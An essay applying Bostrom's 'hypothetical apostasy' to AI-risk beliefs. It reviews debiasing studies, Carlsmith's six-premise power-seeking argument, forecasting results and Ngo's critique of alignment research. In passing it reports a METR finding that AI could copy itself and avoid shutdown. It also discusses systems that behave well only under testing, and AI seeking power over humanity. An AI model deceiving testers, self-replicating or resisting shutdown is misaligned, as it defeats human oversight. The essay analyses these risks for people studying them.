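The most favourable result concerns the basic task of arguing against oneself. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments with 150 participants. One tested how people judge new evidence on a social issue about which they already have an opinion, and the other how they test an impression of someone's personality. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and led others to consider the opposite possibility, either through instructions or through materials that made it more noticeable. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than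 the appeal to fairness did.

This supports Bostrom's decision to set a definite task. The person in his post already believes they are open-minded, so telling them to be open-minded would probably change little. However, Lord and colleagues asked people to consider another possibility while judging something, not to make the most persuasive case for it. A one-sided case might introduce its own bias.

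Listing counterarguments can help experts too. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) studied anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number someone has just mentioned. In a real-world setting, they suggested a value for a used car to car experts and asked for an estimate. Experts who first listed arguments against the suggested value were less influenced by it. The result is encouraging for people who know a subject well, but giving up a cause they have promoted for years is much harder than discounting a number they have just heard.

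Listing more arguments is not always better. In *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker studied hindsight bias, the feeling that a known outcome was predictable. They asked participants to list either two or ten ways an event could have turned out differently, and those asked for ten showed more hindsight bias. Thinking of ten was hard, and participants seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were far-fetched.

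That supports the one-page limit, since a writer who needs only one or two arguments is less likely to run out. But a writer who struggles to fill even a page may conclude that the view must be sound, when the struggle could equally mean that they know too little about the other side. Vaniver's advice to list every question whose answer could defeat the view makes this mistake more likely than Bostrom's instructions do.

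Writing for an imaginary jury requires the writer to read their own text as a stranger would. Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested what happens when people do this. Participants in two experiments gave arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, then evaluated arguments presented as other people's, one of which was their own. Among the participants who did not notice, 56 per cent in the first experiment and 58 per cent in the second rejected the argument they had given minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it when their answer had been wrong, so treating the argument as someone else's made them more discerning and not just more hostile.

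The finding suggests that the suspicion created by the supposed bribe is useful. But Trouche's participants were deceived, whereas someone writing an apostasy knows who wrote it. Bostrom also directs the suspicion at the new text, while the experiment suggests that the writer's old arguments need it at least as much, because the writer has stopped checking them. A writer could set out the best case for the old view, leave it for a few weeks and then assess it as if a rival had sent it.

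Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001) provide some support for Yudkowsky's advice to find a real believer. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, they compared groups in which one member sincerely disagreed with groups in which someone played one of three versions of devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter stimulated better thinking than any of the three. This counts against pretending to have abandoned a view, at least as a substitute for talking to someone who has. But Nemeth and colleagues measured how dissent affected listeners, and an apostasy is mainly meant to affect the person who writes it.

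Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele (2022) studied the person who argues, and their result is the most worrying for Bostrom's exercise. For *Self-Persuasion*, they ran field experiments at international debating competitions, where the organisers randomly assign experienced debaters to one side of a motion. Debaters moved towards the side they had to defend, both in their beliefs about relevant facts and in their confidence that their position was right. The effect was smaller than in earlier laboratory studies, but it persisted after debaters had spent an hour hearing the other side's arguments, and when the researchers multiplied the reward for accurate answers by ten.

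This is troubling because debaters are assigned their sides at random. Suppose two debaters both think a factual claim is 50 per cent likely to be true. After preparing opposite sides, one puts it at 55 per cent and the other at 45. The ten-point gap comes from which side each had to argue, which is not evidence about the claim. A writer whose confidence falls from 80 to 70 per cent after an apostasy could be responding in the same way, and it would feel just like learning something. The stakes in Bostrom's exercise may make this worse by encouraging the writer to argue harder.

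The same effect is also a reason to do the exercise. Bostrom's believer has spent years defending one side. If an assigned speech can shift a debater's beliefs, those years of voluntary advocacy have probably inflated the believer's confidence too. Writing a page for the other side may undo some of that, though the two effects won't necessarily cancel out.

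## Use on AI-risk beliefs and research agendas

No published text about AI risk appears to be labelled a hypothetical apostasy, though some people may have written one privately, as Bostrom's instructions allow. The most similar public text is *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023) by Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety. In it, he explained why he distrusted very high estimates of the danger, such as an 80 per cent chance of doom by 2070. He wrote that he was largely arguing against a "Nuño of the past", who had absorbed a worldview common among rationalists between 2016 and 2019.

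That earlier Sempere would have qualified for Bostrom's jury. But Sempere was stating doubts he held at the time, not pretending to have abandoned a belief. He still thought AI risk was important and put the chance of doom at about 10 per cent.

### Doubts about where the arguments came from

Much of the essay is about how people come to believe in AI risk. A small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments that advanced AI is dangerous, and no comparable group had spent as long looking for counterarguments. People who find the case absurd usually move on, so nobody may ever write the strongest sceptical case. If ten people search for arguments on one side and one person searches on the other, a fair-minded reader will meet far more arguments for the first side, even if it is wrong. A member of Sempere's forecasting group compared this to Christian apologetics, where believers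 have an answer to every common objection and few sceptics spend years preparing a reply.

Sempere also distrusted long chains of reasoning built from imprecise concepts. Many of the arguments he had absorbed were about an AI quite unlike today's systems, which learn from large amounts of data. He thought some of the old worries still applied, but couldn't tell which or how much. Perhaps an arbitrarily powerful AI would be dangerous, but the systems of the next few decades might show only milder forms of the same problems.

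His other doubts came from experience. People who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area tended to become more worried about AI. He had also taken part in a rationality camp that separated young people from their normal lives, and he thought this kind of isolation makes people more willing to accept unusual ideas, whether or not they are true.

One reader replied that selection matters less in a field this old, because a tenfold imbalance in effort distorts the picture badly when people are looking for the tenth argument but much less when they are looking for the thousandth. The same reader thought modern methods had increased the danger, because developers have little idea what goes on inside the systems they train. Another reader put the risk this century near 5 per cent, having already discounted the views of more worried people for much the same reasons as Sempere, and so saw little need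 to go lower.

Bostrom's jurors could fairly complain that these arguments don't show what is wrong with the view. Sempere's colleagues admitted that the point about selection would also count against a correct scientific theory when it was new and had few supporters. The selection point gives a believer reason to be less confident, but a fatal objection has to show that something in the case for the view is false.

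### Attacking one premise out of six

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) divides its case into six premises, which makes it a convenient target for a hypothetical apostasy. In April 2021, Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, people will be able to build, at a feasible cost, highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would do for them | 65% |
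| 2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| 3. It will be much harder to build such systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems will seek power in damaging ways, costing, say, more than $1 trillion | 65% |
| 5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
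| 6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives the overall estimate:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5 per cent.

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Carlsmith's argument needs all six premises, so disproving any one would reduce the product of their probabilities to zero. A writer therefore can't choose which premise to attack by ranking the objections by severity. Premise 3 is a reasonable choice because Carlsmith thought it more likely to be false than true.

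If the writer persuades the jury to cut the probability of premise 3 from 40 to 10 per cent, the overall probability falls to about 1.3 per cent. The odds on the premise fall sixfold, from 2:3 to 1:9, so the writer needs evidence six times as likely to turn up if the premise is false as if it is true.

Reports that current chatbots are polite and obedient would probably fall well short of refuting the premise. It concerns whether systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or military strategy would avoid seeking power on every input they meet once in use. The premise also compares systems that pass this test with systems that fail it, so the writer can argue against it in two ways. One is to show that a system that passes is little harder to build than one that fails. The other is to show that the failures would be so obvious before release that nobody would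 want to deploy those systems. Either way, the writer has to explain why results from weaker systems should hold for stronger ones. The writer must also address deception, because a system that behaves well only during testing would look very attractive to deploy.

Some people who think AI risk is high would reject the multiplication itself. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has argued that disaster can come about in many ways. Carlsmith's product counts only the scenarios in which all six premises are true, so the 1.3 per cent leaves out catastrophes that happen when premise 3 is false. With that premise at 10 per cent, the chance that premises 1 and 2 are true and premise 3 is false is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.90, or about 47 per cent. If misuse or some other failure had a 3 per cent chance of causing catastrophe in those scenarios, that would add 1.4 percentage points,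 more than doubling the total.

Sempere felt social pressure to accept Soares's argument and drop the matter. He wrote that a careful breakdown may produce a low estimate because the method is biased or because disaster really does require several separate steps, and he wanted to give some probability to each explanation. A writer can make almost any outcome look unlikely by listing enough steps, or likely by listing enough routes. It helps to estimate the chance of catastrophe twice, once assuming a premise is true and once assuming it is false, because the second estimate has to include routes that don't depend on the premise.

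### Which premises have become harder to attack

A sceptic writing in 2021 could have filled the page with reasons why AI would not become capable enough to be dangerous. Progress in 2025 and 2026 has made that attack on premise 1 much weaker. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records in geopolitical forecasting, had underestimated progress most. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems until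 about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

Some errors were smaller. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close, although forecasters underestimated the score on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, by 20 percentage points.

Premise 2 has also become harder to dispute now that AI companies bring in so much revenue. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

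Forecasters have been revising their dates. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, came out in April 2025. FutureSearch gave the most conservative of the forecasts published for it and found the scenario far-fetched at the time. A year later, the company thought many of the scenario's specific predictions were close to reality and was updating its own forecasts. Todd reports that events have moved at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace.

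Premises 3 to 5 have to be judged separately, because a system can be extremely capable without seeking power. If premises 1 and 2 both rose to 95 per cent and the rest stayed the same, Carlsmith's product would be about 9 per cent. Cutting premise 3 to 10 per cent would then reduce the product to 2.2 per cent, so a good argument against that premise would now lower the product by more than it would have in 2021.

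### When believers met real critics

Someone who writes an apostasy has to imagine the critics, but people can also argue with real ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, published in 2024, describes an eight-week debate in April and May 2023 between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The worried participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists.

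Participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would most change either group's estimate. They focused on questions that would have answers by 2030. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median worried participant for 31.

The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The worried group moved much further in percentage points, but each median changed by a fifth of its starting value. The worried group's final median was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Many participants did not credit the arguments for whatever changes they had made.

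Misunderstanding does not explain this, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would follow and how soon. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

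The worried participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. One example was a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. That was among the best cruxes the two groups found, but the institute calculated that a top crux would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between them.

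So even a well-written page of careful theory would probably not have persuaded these sceptics. They may have been unusually hard to persuade, because the institute chose people who disagreed strongly. Adversarial collaborations on other subjects have had more effect. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of the scholars asked described some change of belief, 24 per cent reported none and 41 per cent gave answers too complicated to classify.

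The exchange grew out of a larger forecasting tournament in 2022, some of whose questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the progress that AI actually made on four benchmarks, compared with 24.6 per cent from experts. But across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had no clear relation to how high they thought the long-term risks were.

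### Bostrom on when to build superintelligence

Bostrom himself has published an argument for accepting considerable AI risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers when it would be best to build AI far more capable than humans, counting only the interests of people alive today. Those people will all die if nothing changes, but a safe superintelligence might let them live much longer.

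Suppose someone would live another 40 years without superintelligence, and 1,000 with it if all went well. Building it immediately lengthens their expected life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 96 per cent. Waiting can still be better if safety research is making progress. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent now, and the person has a 1 per cent chance of dying in the next year. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it brings the chance of catastrophe below about 19.2 per cent.

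Bostrom doesn't call the paper an apostasy, and he doesn't dispute the belief in AI risk in it. He challenges a conclusion that people often draw from that belief, that a large risk of extinction is reason enough for a long delay. Anyone writing an apostasy on AI risk needs to decide whether they are attacking the belief or the conclusion, because someone can accept Carlsmith's estimate and still oppose a long delay.

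A major objection is that the comparison includes ordinary life and death, great longevity and extinction, but leaves out outcomes worse than extinction. For instance, powerful people might align AI to themselves and use it to hold everyone else in servitude forever. The long lifespans that make Bostrom's good outcome valuable would make this one correspondingly bad, so even a small chance of it could change the comparison's result.

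### A former insider's change of mind

Richard Ngo worked on safety at DeepMind and joined OpenAI in 2021. He now writes that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of the attraction. In *What just happened?* (2026), he argues that alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, helped the leading companies race ahead. While writing it, he reread an old post about the field's reluctance to criticise those companies and found that he had downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

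Ngo still considers the alignment problem real and extremely important, but he no longer trusts the field that works on it. In the essay, he names former colleagues and asks readers to reconsider whom they work for and whom they fund, which is much riskier than writing for the imaginary jury in Bostrom's exercise. But a person who has really changed sides has a reason to make the old side look bad, while someone doing the exercise can return to the old view without embarrassment.

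Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Paul Christiano and others justified this work as a first step towards supervising AI on tasks too difficult for people to check. Ngo writes that the next step more or less never came, while the technique helped turn language models into successful products such as ChatGPT. Christiano disputes the technique's importance and thinks training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect. Ngo answers that OpenAI's testers preferred a small model trained with human feedback to a model more than 100 times larger trained without it.

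Ngo also criticises the claim that speeding up AI now makes later progress less sudden by using up the easy improvements. Different people made this argument about algorithms, investment and computing power, each assuming that something else would hold progress back later. He objects that arguments this flexible let researchers justify whatever they already wanted to do, though he isn't confident that faster progress has been bad for the world.

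### Questions for a research agenda

A research agenda depends on assumptions about how the work will help, and its authors rarely write them all down. A hypothetical apostasy on an agenda would argue that one of these assumptions is false and the work therefore useless or harmful. Ngo's history suggests several places to look:

- Will the method still work on much more capable systems? Ngo expects most current research on supervising AI to produce useful training data for today's models but to fail on far stronger ones.
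- Does the benefit depend on a second step, and is anyone taking it?
- If the method succeeds, will companies use it mainly to make their products more capable?
- Would the same argument have justified almost any other project?

A moderate critique of an agenda would suggest a better experiment. These questions are about whether to run the experiments at all.

Researchers who took their assumptions from other people can't easily attack them. They may first need to write out the case for their work without looking anything up, and note where they get stuck. Someone who had talked individually with about 75 fellows on AI safety and governance programmes thought that a large fraction of them couldn't explain from scratch why AI is dangerous. Fellows have only 8 to 12 weeks to finish a project they can show employers, and it is embarrassing to admit confusion about why they are there. A fellow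 who can't make the case hasn't necessarily chosen a bad project, because people can also come to understand the problem by doing the research.

Ngo wants people to state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and later to admit when events have disproved those beliefs or announce that their reasons have changed. He prefers statements from individuals because it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a group's statement.

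Another researcher replied that people get almost no credit for what they decide not to do. In early 2023 this researcher's group noticed several ways to make language models more capable, but did not discuss them publicly and worked on theory instead. The group then had trouble finding money and keeping staff. Someone whose apostasy persuades them to drop a research agenda may have the same trouble, and knowing this could stop them from writing a convincing apostasy.

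Results can also force researchers to revise their agenda. A team that hopes to explain fully what happens inside neural networks may find this too hard and turn to less ambitious work that could help sooner. A member could have written an apostasy years earlier challenging the assumption that a full explanation would arrive in time, but would have had to guess how hard the problem was. The new agenda would also rest on an assumption, that a partial explanation is enough to catch dangerous behaviour.
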